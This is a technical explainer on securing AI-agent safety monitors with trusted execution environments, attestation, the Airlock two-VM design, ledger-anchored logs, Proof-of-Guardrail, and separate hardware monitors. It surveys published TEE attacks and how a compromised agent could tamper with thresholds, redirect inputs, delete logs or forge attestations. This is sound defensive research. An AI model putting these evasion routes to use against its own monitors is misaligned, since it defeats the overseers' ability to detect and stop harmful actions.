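The measurements have to reach someone outside the server, and the host's kernel carries all the messages. TDX uses signatures to keep the kernel from falsifying them:

1. A trusted computer elsewhere, the verifier, sends the virtual machine a new random number.
2. The virtual machine asks the TDX module for a report and includes the random number.
3. The processor adds the measurements and an authentication tag, which it computes with a key that no software can read.
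4. A small Intel program in its own protected region of the server checks the tag and signs the report. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
5. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to Intel through a chain of certificates, that the measurements match the approved monitor, and that the random number is the one it sent.
6. If everything matches, the verifier sends the virtual machine its secrets, such as the password for the company's email account.

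The random number prevents the host from replaying a quote that it saved before someone changed the software. The quote should also contain a hash of the virtual machine's public key. Otherwise the host could get a valid quote from a genuine monitor, send it to the verifier with the host's own public key, and receive the password.

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, an internet standards document, separates the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the verifier's conclusion. With an AI monitor, the verifier might belong to an auditor and the relying party might be the email provider, which could refuse to send anything for an agent without an approved monitor. The auditor and the email provider both also rely on Intel. The TDX module's source code is public, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed.

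### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), was introduced in 2015 and protects a selected part of one application, called an enclave. This keeps the trusted computing base small, because the enclave only needs to contain the code that handles secrets. A short program that compares a score with 0.8 would suit an enclave. But an enclave depends on the untrusted kernel for files, network connections and every other operating-system service, so it is vulnerable to Iago attacks.

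A confidential virtual machine runs its own protected kernel, which handles the monitor's system calls. This allows a large monitor with a language model and many libraries to run with few or no changes, but it adds the whole guest kernel to the trusted computing base. If that kernel is Linux, the trusted computing base is far too large to count as a reference monitor.

| Technology | What it protects | What tracks ownership of memory | What signs or issues the evidence |
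|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | A table of enclave pages, closed to outside software | An Intel enclave |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Ownership bits and the TDX module's records | An Intel enclave |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | One table for the whole system | A separate security processor on the chip |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | A table that Arm's most privileged firmware controls | Firmware that manages the realms |

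The guest kernel still gets some information from the host. In TDX, the host can manipulate the descriptions of the machine's hardware, the data from virtual devices, the clock and some sources of randomness. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, explains that Linux's developers traditionally worried mostly about attacks from applications and a limited set of attacks from outside the machine. A confidential virtual machine also has to defend its kernel against the hypervisor that runs it, so Linux allows only a few specially hardened device drivers inside a TDX machine. Iago attacks have fewer routes into a confidential virtual machine than into an enclave, but some remain.

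### What GPU support adds

Many monitors run their classifier on a graphics processor (GPU), outside the memory that the main processor protects. Without further protection, the host could read the classifier's parameters or change its scores as they travel between the two chips.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this protection on a large scale. The protection works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the driver in that virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU and derives keys from it to protect their traffic. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

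In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much processor-enforced isolation slows AI workloads on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured language models lost about 1–3% of their throughput, and training lost 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine.

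Badly configured software lost 30–40% of its performance, mainly because protection added about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sent the GPU a piece of work. In a synthetic test that sent 181 separate pieces of work per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the test recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one piece, protection made the step take only 1.04 times as long.

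The 1–3% figure may not hold for a safety classifier. Asad and Grunseid also found large slowdowns for models that read a lot of text and write very little, as a classifier does when it reads a long tool call and returns one score. Much of that slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, so a classifier small enough for one GPU might avoid it. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed.

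### The three attacks on a protected monitor

The company could move the monitor on the example server into a confidential virtual machine and leave the agent on the ordinary host. If the agent then took over the host's kernel, it could no longer lower a risk score in the monitor's memory, raise the threshold unnoticed or copy the monitor's keys.

A compromised host can still stop the monitor. Cheng and colleagues write that Intel's TDX cannot guarantee availability, because the adversary controls the computing resources that a protected machine needs. *SEV SNP*, a presentation by AMD's Brijesh Singh, lists the same limit for AMD's processors, where the hypervisor keeps control of scheduling. Safety then depends on whether the agent can do anything dangerous while the monitor is down. If the monitor's protected virtual machine holds the only copy of the email password, stopping the monitor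 also prevents the agent from sending email.

Input redirection is harder to block. In the earlier attack, the kernel passed the monitor a harmless request and used the approval for a harmful one. If the monitor itself sends the email it approved, over an encrypted connection to the provider, the kernel cannot substitute a different one after the check.

The host can still do anything that doesn't depend on the monitor. It can read the customer database if the file is on its own disk, and copy it to any address it can reach over the network. The kernel can also change a request before the monitor receives it. The monitor would score the altered request correctly but wrongly log it as the agent's. TDX doesn't protect memory that a protected machine shares with the host, so the agent and the monitor have to authenticate their messages themselves. As with signed tool calls, this works only if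 the agent also runs in a protected environment.

The limits of hardware enclaves' protection against physical attacks are easy to miss. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide for AI, repeats a claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but its source is a company that stores digital assets for clients. Singh's presentation excludes advanced physical attacks, such as attacks on the processor's voltage or on its data connections while it runs.

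### Why Airlock uses two virtual machines

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a complete design for AI agents. It is meant to let a supervisor keep enforcing its rules after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host operating system. The adversary may control the agent's kernel, the host's kernel and the hypervisor, and may use them together.

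The simplest plan, putting OpenShell's agent and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine, would protect both from the host but wouldn't protect the supervisor from the agent. The two would share a guest kernel, and an agent that took over that kernel could change the supervisor's rules, as it could on an ordinary server. The processor wouldn't prevent this, because it protects the virtual machine against access from outside and the agent runs inside it.

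If only the supervisor ran in a confidential virtual machine, the agent would still be on the host and could use any route around the supervisor that the host offers. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore use two confidential virtual machines. The "workload" one contains the agent and its tools, and the "Airlock" one contains the supervisor, the policies and the passwords. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) isolates them from each other and from the host.

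The agent's virtual machine must also have no other way to communicate with the outside. Before the two machines can communicate, each gives Arm's firmware a policy that identifies the other by the measurement of its initial software. If the policies agree, the firmware maps a region of memory into only those two machines and removes any memory that the agent's machine shared with the host. Neither machine can later change its policy, and the policy appears in the Airlock machine's attestation. A verifier can therefore check both which supervisor is running and that the agent is confined.

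The agent's virtual machine has two virtual devices for reaching the outside world, one for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. If the agent tries to email the customer database, a small program in its virtual machine normally intercepts the request and forwards it. An agent that controls its own kernel can disable that program, but the only network device still leads to the Airlock machine. The supervisor there applies OpenShell's network rules, opens the connection if they allow it, and adds the real password.

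The Airlock machine serves the agent's whole file system, including its boot disk, as a directory. A policy engine on that machine checks each request that arrives, so its rules also apply to the agent's kernel. Some reads and writes happen first in the agent machine's own memory, and not all of them reach the engine. The engine sets the agent's permissions for a file when the agent opens it.

This design comes close to meeting two of Anderson's three requirements. The agent can't alter the supervisor from its own machine, and it can't reach files or the network without it. The third is a problem because the Airlock machine runs a full Linux kernel as well as the supervisor and the software behind the virtual devices. The device software processes requests that a hostile agent can craft freely, so a flaw in it could let the agent into the Airlock machine. The agent has far less code to attack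 than it would in an ordinary kernel, but nobody has proved that code correct.

As in OpenShell itself, the supervisor's rules don't judge what a message means, so a company that also wanted the 0.8 threshold would have to run its classifier in the Airlock machine or behind it.

### Airlock's costs and limits

Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock with OpenClaw on 12 benchmark tasks, six times each, and compared it with OpenShell in a single virtual machine. The average task took 91.4 seconds under Airlock and 85.7 under OpenShell, a 7% increase. Local work, such as running commands and handling files, took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. The averages are noisy because the agent didn't take the same steps each time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner under Airlock, where the agent took fewer steps on average.

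Separate tests showed larger slowdowns for particular operations. Data moved 51–70% more slowly between the two virtual machines than between two programs in one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but a program that forced every small write onto the disk completed 35% fewer writes per second. These slowdowns would barely affect an agent that mostly calls a language model, but they would noticeably slow one that moves large files.

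No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available when the team did this work, so they used an emulator to check that Airlock worked. They measured its speed on a small Arm board that lacks the necessary hardware, with software imitating the protected environment. The timings are therefore approximate, and the team expects lower overhead on real hardware, partly because some interrupts could go straight to the virtual machine. The case for Airlock's security rests on its design. The experiments measured performance, so they can't show how long Airlock would hold against an agent trying to escape. Moving it to Intel or AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

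Airlock's threat model excludes physical attacks, denial of service, and misuse of services that the policy allows. Excluding denial of service matters less than it might seem, because the agent's disk and network go through the Airlock machine, so a host that stopped the supervisor would also cut the agent off from both. Airlock reduces covert channels between the agent and the host, such as the timing of shared hardware, but does not close them.

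### Logs anchored outside the machine

A forward-secure log keeps an intruder from rewriting old entries but not from deleting the latest ones. Airlock addresses this by anchoring the log, which means sending its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that adds new entries and never changes or removes old ones.

The logger in the Airlock machine numbers each record and adds a hash of the previous record. Every two seconds, it groups the new records and uses a Merkle tree to compute a short fingerprint of the group. It sends the ledger this fingerprint, the range of record numbers, and as many of the records as fit into 8 kilobytes. The ledger returns a signed receipt. An investigator can later compare the records on the machine with the fingerprints on the ledger.

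If an adversary deleted entries 980 to 1,000, as in the earlier example, the ledger would still show that the entries had existed and would often hold their contents. The logger also sends a record every ten seconds when nothing is happening, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a stopped logger.

An adversary might still take over the Airlock machine and act within the two seconds before the next group goes out. For most actions, Airlock accepts this risk. For a new encrypted web connection it doesn't, because nobody can take back data that has left the machine. The supervisor holds such a connection until the ledger has confirmed the record of it. This delay averaged 259 milliseconds, and an average task opened 14.6 connections, which adds

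$$14.6 \times 0.259 \approx 3.8 \text{ seconds}$$

per task. With the ledger switched on, the average task took 95.0 seconds, about 11% longer than in the single virtual machine.

The logger also has to prove that the attested software wrote the records. It signs in to the ledger with a private key, and the first record in the log is the Airlock machine's attestation, which includes a hash of that key's certificate and an identifier for the current startup. If an adversary copied the attestation to the start of a forged log, the key or the startup identifier on the later entries wouldn't match.

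Anchoring has limits. Anyone reading the log must trust Microsoft's service and get an up-to-date copy from it. An adversary who controls the Airlock machine can add false records, which the ledger will also preserve. Connection records show where each connection went but not everything that passed through it. Even so, an agent that takes over the Airlock machine can no longer erase the evidence of how it got there, except for the last few seconds.

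### Proof-of-Guardrail

Attestation can also help people who use an agent running on somebody else's computer, since they otherwise have only the developer's word that the agent has a guardrail. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove that a particular guardrail ran when the agent produced a particular answer, without revealing the agent's private instructions.

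The developer puts a published program, containing the guardrail, into a protected environment, which measures it. The program then loads the private agent and handles everything that goes in or out of it. For a user's request $x$ and the agent's response $r$, the program asks for an attestation that contains its own measurement $m$ and the value

$$d = H(x, r).$$

The user computes the expected measurement from the published code and computes the hash from the conversation. If both match the values in the attestation and the signature is valid, the published program produced that response to that request. If the attestation were not linked to the response, a developer could run a guarded agent only to collect attestations and answer users with an unguarded one.

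Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code ten times and the attestation and the response a hundred times each, and the check caught every change. Running in the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25–38% slower. The paper reports an average of 34%, though the plain mean of its four measurements is about 30%. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 price of one that could have run the agent without protection. Over 30 days that is about $138 instead of $7.50, an increase that is small for a company, though large for a hobbyist.

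The protected environment was Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which relies on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation and for the measurement. It protects users from the developer who rents the machine but not from Amazon. One of the two guardrails used Llama Guard 3, which ran on an outside service. The attestation therefore proved that the program followed its published rules and called the service, but the user had to trust the service to run the right classifier. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that protecting one component of an agent doesn't automatically protect its memory, its tools or its connections to other agents.

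Jin and colleagues write that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety", because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, so nearly half of such content could carry a valid attestation. A malicious developer can also study the published guardrail and look for ways to get harmful answers past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected environment, it might interfere with the guardrail after the measurement, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only text prompts there.

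### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation is evidence that approved software started in a genuine protected environment, a point *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) covers in more detail. The software may still have flaws. Suppose the approved monitor mishandles unusually long email addresses, and an agent uses this to take control of it. The monitor's measurement was correct at startup and doesn't change after the takeover, because the registers record what the machine loaded, not what later happened in its memory.

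Asking for a new attestation every minute wouldn't reveal the takeover. The fresh random number proves that the signature is new, but the measurement inside the report can be months old. The compromised monitor would still have its keys and passwords, so it could answer every challenge and approve whatever the agent wanted. TDX makes the virtual machine's owner responsible for preventing an attacker from redirecting a program's execution in this way. Restarting the monitor from approved software would remove such an intruder, at least until the agent used the flaw again.

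If the monitor reads its threshold from an unmeasured file, monitors with thresholds of 0.8 and 1.1 produce identical attestations. The designers can fix this by measuring the file, as Airlock does with the policy that confines its virtual machines. The verifier then learns that the threshold is 0.8, but not whether 0.8 is a sensible choice. Somebody also has to keep a list of approved measurements, and every change to the monitor's code, its kernel or its measured settings produces a new measurement. If a version stays on the list after a flaw in it becomes known, the host can start that version and still pass attestation.

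Some researchers want to attest behaviour as well as code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. This is closer to what a safety team wants to know. But somebody has to write limits that exclude harmful actions, and AEGIS can assess only the actions it observes. If a compromised kernel supplies those observations, AEGIS may produce a validly signed but false account of the agent's behaviour.

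## How well trusted execution environments have held up

An attestation is only as reliable as the processor that signs it, and researchers have broken SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the three main protections on Intel and AMD processors. Some attacks require only a program on the same machine, many require control of the host's kernel or hypervisor, and others require someone to open the server. Intel and AMD have released fixes for most of the software attacks, but they mostly rely on building security to prevent the physical ones.

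### Code on the same machine

The most serious attacks on trusted execution environments would be those that require only the ability to run programs, because an AI agent can usually do that from the start. The best-known example is Foreshadow, which researchers disclosed in 2018 and which affected Intel's SGX. It used a side channel, inferring secret data from the side effects of a computation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that such attacks exploit the shortcuts processors take to save time and let other software on the machine read protected memory. Intel fixed Foreshadow with processor updates.

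Google and Intel reviewed Intel's TDX module in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports four flaws that could let a malicious hypervisor or a malicious protected virtual machine leak the module's confidential memory. A design like Airlock gives the agent its own confidential virtual machine, so on an Intel server, an agent that took over its guest kernel might have had all the privileges it needed to exploit these flaws.

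The review also found a fifth flaw, which let a hypervisor take complete control of a protected virtual machine. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. But the module keeps growing. Support for moving running virtual machines between servers and for nesting one inside another added 34,862 lines of code, about four times as much as all the C code in seL4. The reviewers couldn't examine a closed-source Intel program that checks the machine's configuration, and they excluded some side channels from the review.

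### Control of the host

A monitor in a confidential virtual machine is supposed to remain secure even if an agent takes over the host's kernel. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that required only control of the host.

| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker could do | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntrySign (2025) | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Load altered microcode, the processor's own low-level instructions | Updates released |
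| RMPocalypse (2025) | AMD servers, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Corrupt the table that tracks who owns each page of memory | Updates released |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Redirect programs inside a protected virtual machine | Updates released |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Read and change protected memory, and forge attestation reports | Updates released |
| TDX module flaw (2026) | Intel TDX | Take complete control of a protected virtual machine | Fixed |

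AMD at first listed only its Zen 1 to Zen 4 processor designs as vulnerable to EntrySign and later added Zen 5, the newest of these, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. RMPocalypse required administrator privileges on the host, as Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* explains, and threatened the integrity of protected memory. An adversary who could change that memory unnoticed could once again raise the monitor's threshold from 0.8 to 1.1.

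StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors, could expose a protected machine's private encryption keys and let an attacker run code in its kernel (The Hacker News, 2026). AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, and the German research centre CISPA announced the flaw in January 2026 (Theobald, *StackWarp*, 2026). A cloud company that installed updates promptly would therefore have had the fix before the flaw was public. Owners of some embedded processors had to wait for a fix until at least April 2026.

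Several of the attacks on AMD involve a small security processor, separate from the main cores, which sets up the protections and signs the attestation reports. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a hostile host could mislead this processor while the machine was starting. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that a hypervisor could make it write values of the attacker's choice. The security processor runs its own code, but it depends on connections and memory that the host helps to configure.

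AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, and outsiders then found flaws in it. More AMD flaws may have become public partly because researchers had more code to read, so the table doesn't establish that Intel's design is safer.

### A fix that the verifier cannot confirm

A firmware update protects the verifier only if the attestation report accurately shows whether the host has installed it. Otherwise, a hostile host could reinstall an old, vulnerable version and claim to be running the new one.

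AMD tries to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own secret. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret $s_{255}$ and repeatedly applies a one-way hash function:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i).$$

Firmware at version 10 receives $s_{10}$. An adversary who takes over that version can calculate $s_9$ and everything below it, but not $s_{11}$. They can therefore sign reports only for version 10 or older, and a verifier who requires version 11 will reject those reports. The same kind of function that protected earlier entries in the forward-secure log from a later compromise here protects newer firmware versions from a compromise of older ones.

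The scheme fails if anyone obtains $s_{255}$, because every other secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin (2026) showed in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an adversary who controls the host could use software alone to extract this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Whoever has the secret can sign a valid report for any firmware version on that chip.

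AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step of the attack as a legacy problem that AMD mitigated in 2021, and the company told Shen and Qin that the second step needs no action because it depends on the first. But SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from a hostile host, which can reinstall the firmware that preceded the 2021 fix. The version-specific secrets were supposed to reveal such a rollback, but on a Milan processor, a report that names the repaired version is no longer good evidence that the repaired version is running. A verifier can still refuse all Milan processors.

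### Physical access

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks that cost far less than many people had assumed. All three used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. The first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

Battering RAM, which worked against both SGX and SEV-SNP, could read protected data and corrupt or replay encrypted memory on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven, one of the universities involved, says that the device costs less than 50 euros and that the attack worked despite software fixes Intel and AMD had made after BadRAM, a similar attack from 2024. WireTap broke SGX, also on DDR4, by intercepting data moving between the processor and memory. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* notes that both teams assumed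 full access to the server's software as well as its hardware.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to DDR5, the newer memory that current servers use. The researchers built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from secondhand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. They extracted Intel attestation keys from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also obtained signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The attacker also has to compromise the operating-system kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out.

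The Hacker News describes another attack, DDRop, which works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX and uses an interposer that costs under $200. These designs don't guarantee that the processor gets the latest copy of its data rather than an old one, a property called freshness. Cheng and colleagues had identified the same gap in TDX from its design documents.

Manufacturers gave up some protection to make the technology practical on large servers. Early SGX could protect 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version can protect a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel adopted a simpler form of memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change this on existing processors with a microcode update, so they expect attacks that exploit it to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

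### What a stolen attestation key can claim

An attacker who reads one monitor's memory compromises only that monitor. Stealing an attestation key is worse because the attacker can then forge attestations for software that isn't running anywhere.

Suppose an auditor releases the password to the company's email account only to a monitor with a threshold of 0.8. Without running any monitor, someone with a stolen key could sign a report containing the approved measurements, the auditor's fresh random number and their own public key. The report would pass every check, so the auditor would send them the password.

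The false report needn't describe the machine the key came from. Chuang and colleagues could use an extracted key to sign reports on any processor. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks with evidence from a different computer, while running the GPU's work without protection. A company could use the same method to claim falsely that a safety classifier had examined every tool call on a protected GPU. A log that begins with a forged attestation could also be false, because receipts from an outside ledger prove when entries arrived but not which software wrote them.

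### The vendors' threat models

A threat model states which attackers a product is meant to stop. AMD's entire response to TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), is that it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel takes the same position. The exclusion isn't new, and it suits the market these products were made for, in which customers rent servers from large cloud companies that lock their data centres. AMD doesn't apply the exclusion rigidly. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), it announced updates for a security processor flaw that required physical access, although it considered the flaw outside the threat model.

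Excluding physical attacks matters little against an AI agent. Neither an agent that controls the host's kernel nor an intruder working over the network can install a device on the motherboard, so host-level attacks are the ones that matter for both. To carry one out, an agent would have to take over the kernel and then find an unpatched server or a new flaw. The one exception is that an agent could forge reports without touching any hardware if it obtained an attestation key that a person had extracted elsewhere.

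Protection against a cloud company's staff depends on the company. Cameras and locked cages deter a single dishonest employee, as Gloria Z notes, and a customer may reasonably decide that this is enough. However, the company itself could still get to the machines inside the cages.

The exclusion matters most when the machine's owner is the party being checked. A regulator might want proof that an AI developer's own servers run the approved monitor. The developer has a reason to cheat, has unlimited physical access to the servers, and can easily afford $1,000 of equipment for an attack. Anyone who uses attestation to check an owner is therefore relying on protection that the manufacturers have never claimed to provide.

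### The MIRI fellowship assessment

In June 2026, Gloria Z examined this harder case in a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asking whether trusted execution environments could help verify an international agreement to restrict dangerous AI. MIRI doesn't necessarily share the project's conclusions.

The argument in favour starts from existing products. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have designed AI services that run in confidential virtual machines, so they can prove to users that nobody at the company can read their messages. A user's app checks the service's attestation before sending anything. An auditor could make the same check, without seeing any messages, to confirm that every request passes through an approved classifier and is logged. Safety could then be monitored without mass surveillance, and the companies would pay for much of the technology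 because customers want privacy.

But in an agreement between states, the adversary is a government, which might have physical access to its data centres and influence over a chip manufacturer. Gloria Z judges current trusted execution environments "unacceptably vulnerable" under these conditions, and is even more concerned about the chips' secret keys. A few manufacturers generate these keys, and anyone who can use or certify them can sign a false report without having a chip. Another country would have to trust that no manufacturer had done this for its own government.

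Attestation also says nothing about computing that the owner doesn't declare. A hypervisor can start a second virtual machine with no monitor next to the one that the auditor has approved, and the first can't detect it. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, and its owner hides 1% of that capacity. A treaty proposed by MIRI has a strict threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, which the hidden share would reach in

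$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 116 days. Auditors might narrow the gap by measuring electricity use and network traffic, sending the GPUs surprise tasks, or repeating some of the declared computations. Gloria Z regards this as a problem with no settled design.

Even so, Gloria Z considers physical and side-channel attacks fixable through years of testing and repair, and hopes that manufacturers will publish their chip designs so that rival countries can inspect them. The record supports some of this optimism for side channels and firmware. Physical attacks are harder to fix because that means replacing the processors.

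Readers raised several objections when they discussed the assessment online. One thought that any system of private monitoring would soon become surveillance, since governments that wanted more access would only have to change the rules. Another had watched companies use the same technology for decades to restrict what people do with their own computers, and thought nothing good could come of it. Better hardware wouldn't answer either objection, because both concern who would write the approved policy, and a stronger boundary would make a bad policy harder to escape.

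A more technical comment was that auditing the Linux kernel is harder than auditing the hardware, which has a simpler design because manufacturers can't easily change it after a sale. On this view, designs don't need to be published, because a law could make manufacturers show them to outside experts in confidence. The point about Linux is fair, since a confidential virtual machine usually contains a whole Linux kernel. But an expert who approves a design still doesn't know whether the factory built that design, or whether somebody kept a copy of the keys. Another suggestion was to make GPUs that run only approved software, so that auditors wouldn't have to account for every computation. That would deal with the hidden 1%, but it would give somebody control over what all such chips may run.

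### Patches, revocation and custody

Attestation makes patches more useful than on an ordinary server, because the verifier can check that they are installed. The signed report includes version numbers for the firmware and other security-critical parts. When Intel fixes a serious flaw, it can raise the version number, and reports from machines with the old version then show a lower security level. According to SecurityWeek, AMD told customers that a protected virtual machine could confirm the EntrySign fix through its attestation report.

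This works only if the verifier stops accepting the old version. Gloria Z recommends treating that version as insecure as soon as a patch is out. If a company follows this advice, its own monitors will sometimes fail attestation, and its agents will have to stop until somebody updates the servers. Allowing a month for updates, however, gives a hostile host a month to use a published flaw.

A manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key's certificate, and verifiers should then reject anything the key signs. But somebody has to discover the theft first. Chuang and colleagues' key came from an up-to-date machine and produced genuine signatures, so nothing in a forged report would look wrong. A thief would probably go unnoticed if they used the key for a single server, though using it for hundreds of machines might attract attention.

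Physical custody is therefore the main defence against interposers. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to check that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre before trusting it. A stricter verifier accepts only processors on a list. If an auditor has listed 40 processors in a guarded building, the verifier rejects a key from a server kept elsewhere, even if its signature is genuine.

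The list is useful only to the extent that the guards can be trusted. A developer who rents those 40 processors from a large cloud company has to trust the company with the building but not with the software, which is still an improvement on an ordinary server. A regulator who checks a company in the company's own data centre gains much less, because the company employs the guards. The regulator would need inspectors, seals or cameras on the site, or a separate device that the company couldn't open without leaving a trace.

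## The case for separate hardware

A monitor on its own device has a separate processor, memory and software, and ideally a separate power supply, so it doesn't run under the host's kernel. If the example server's monitor moved to such a device, an agent that took over the server's kernel couldn't access the monitor's 0.8 threshold, even by rewriting every page table on the server. The agent also couldn't suspend the monitor, because the server's kernel doesn't schedule the device's processor.

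Trusted execution environments offer less protection than a separate device. A protected virtual machine runs only when the host allows it, and it shares a chip with the software it needs protection from, which made attacks such as Foreshadow possible. A separate device keeps running after the host is compromised, so it can raise an alarm or cut the host off from the network. It is meant for the case where both the host's kernel and hypervisor have already been compromised, when hardening no longer works.

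The device still has to find out what the agent is doing. How much it can see and stop depends on where it sits.

| Form | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coprocessor on a card in the host | The host's main memory | Raise an alarm |
| Network gateway | Traffic that passes through it | Block, delay or limit that traffic |
| Data processing unit | Memory and traffic | Raise an alarm and block traffic |
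| Physical disconnect | Nothing | Break a connection, whatever the software does |

### Copilot

In *Copilot* (2004), Petroni, Fraser and colleagues described a monitor that detects rootkits in the Linux kernel from a card plugged into an ordinary PC. The card was a complete small computer that read the host's main memory through direct memory access, a feature that lets devices such as disk controllers read memory without involving the processor. It therefore did not rely on the host's kernel or require changes to the host's software.

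The card had to know where to look. Linux lists the virtual addresses of important parts of its kernel, but a device on the bus needs physical ones. On the 32-bit machines of the time, most of the kernel's addresses differed from the physical ones by a constant:

$$\text{physical} = \text{virtual} - 3{,}221{,}225{,}472.$$

Virtual address 3,222,274,048 corresponded to physical address 1,048,576. The kernel loads drivers wherever it has room, so the card located them by reading the host's page tables and following them as the processor would.

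Copilot computed hashes of the kernel's code, the drivers' code, and the table the kernel uses to find the code for each system call. It then compared them with hashes it had taken when the administrator believed the kernel was clean. It reported any difference over a separate cable to a laptop, where a person decided whether a rootkit or routine maintenance had caused it. The card also sent the laptop regular reports, so an interruption would attract attention.

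Copilot detected 12 publicly available rootkits, each within 30 seconds of its installation. When Petroni and colleagues tested it on a web server, checking more often slowed the host, probably because the card and the processor competed for the memory and the bus.

| Time between checks | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84% |
| 15 seconds | 1.59% |
| 5 seconds | 3.80% |
| None (continuous) | 13.5% |

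These are good results for a single card, but none of the 12 rootkits was written to evade Copilot. The card also drew its power from the host's bus, which made it less independent than it could have been. A host that reset the bus could interrupt the card, and missing reports would then be the administrator's only sign of a problem.

### What a memory reader misses

Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that their card couldn't pause the host's processor or read its registers, so it could never guarantee that no malicious code had run. The thirty seconds between checks is also long enough for an attacker to email out a database. A card like this is more useful for detecting that the company has lost control of a server than for preventing the loss.

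The card can miss short events that start and end between checks. If it inspects memory every $T$ seconds and a program starts at a random moment and runs for $d$ seconds, the chance that an inspection catches the program is $d/T$, as long as $d$ is smaller than $T$. For a program that runs for three seconds, that chance is 10% if the card checks every 30 seconds and 60% if it checks every five seconds.

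The card also can't reliably read records that change quickly. The host's kernel locks its process list while updating it, but the card can't use that lock and may read a partly updated list. Copilot therefore concentrated on code and tables that shouldn't change. If a rootkit was already present when the card took its reference hashes, the card would treat the compromised kernel as correct.

*ATRA* (Jang et al., 2014) showed that a hostile host can make a memory-reading monitor look for the kernel's data in memory the kernel no longer uses. A monitor can check for this if the processor reports which page tables are in use. An ordinary add-in card doesn't have that information, and providing it requires a change to the processor.

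Even a monitor that reads the right memory has to infer what the system is doing from raw data, a problem known as the semantic gap. Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues (2018) narrowed this gap for firmware by adding instructions to the monitored code that report its behaviour to a separate coprocessor as it runs. Manufacturers sign firmware and the machine checks it at startup, but an attacker can still exploit it later. The reports are easier to interpret than raw memory, though the coprocessor then relies partly on the code it is watching.

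Some designs avoid adding a card. *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes a framework that inspects the host from a coprocessor Intel already includes in the machine. This is cheaper, but it adds Intel's firmware for that coprocessor to the trusted computing base.

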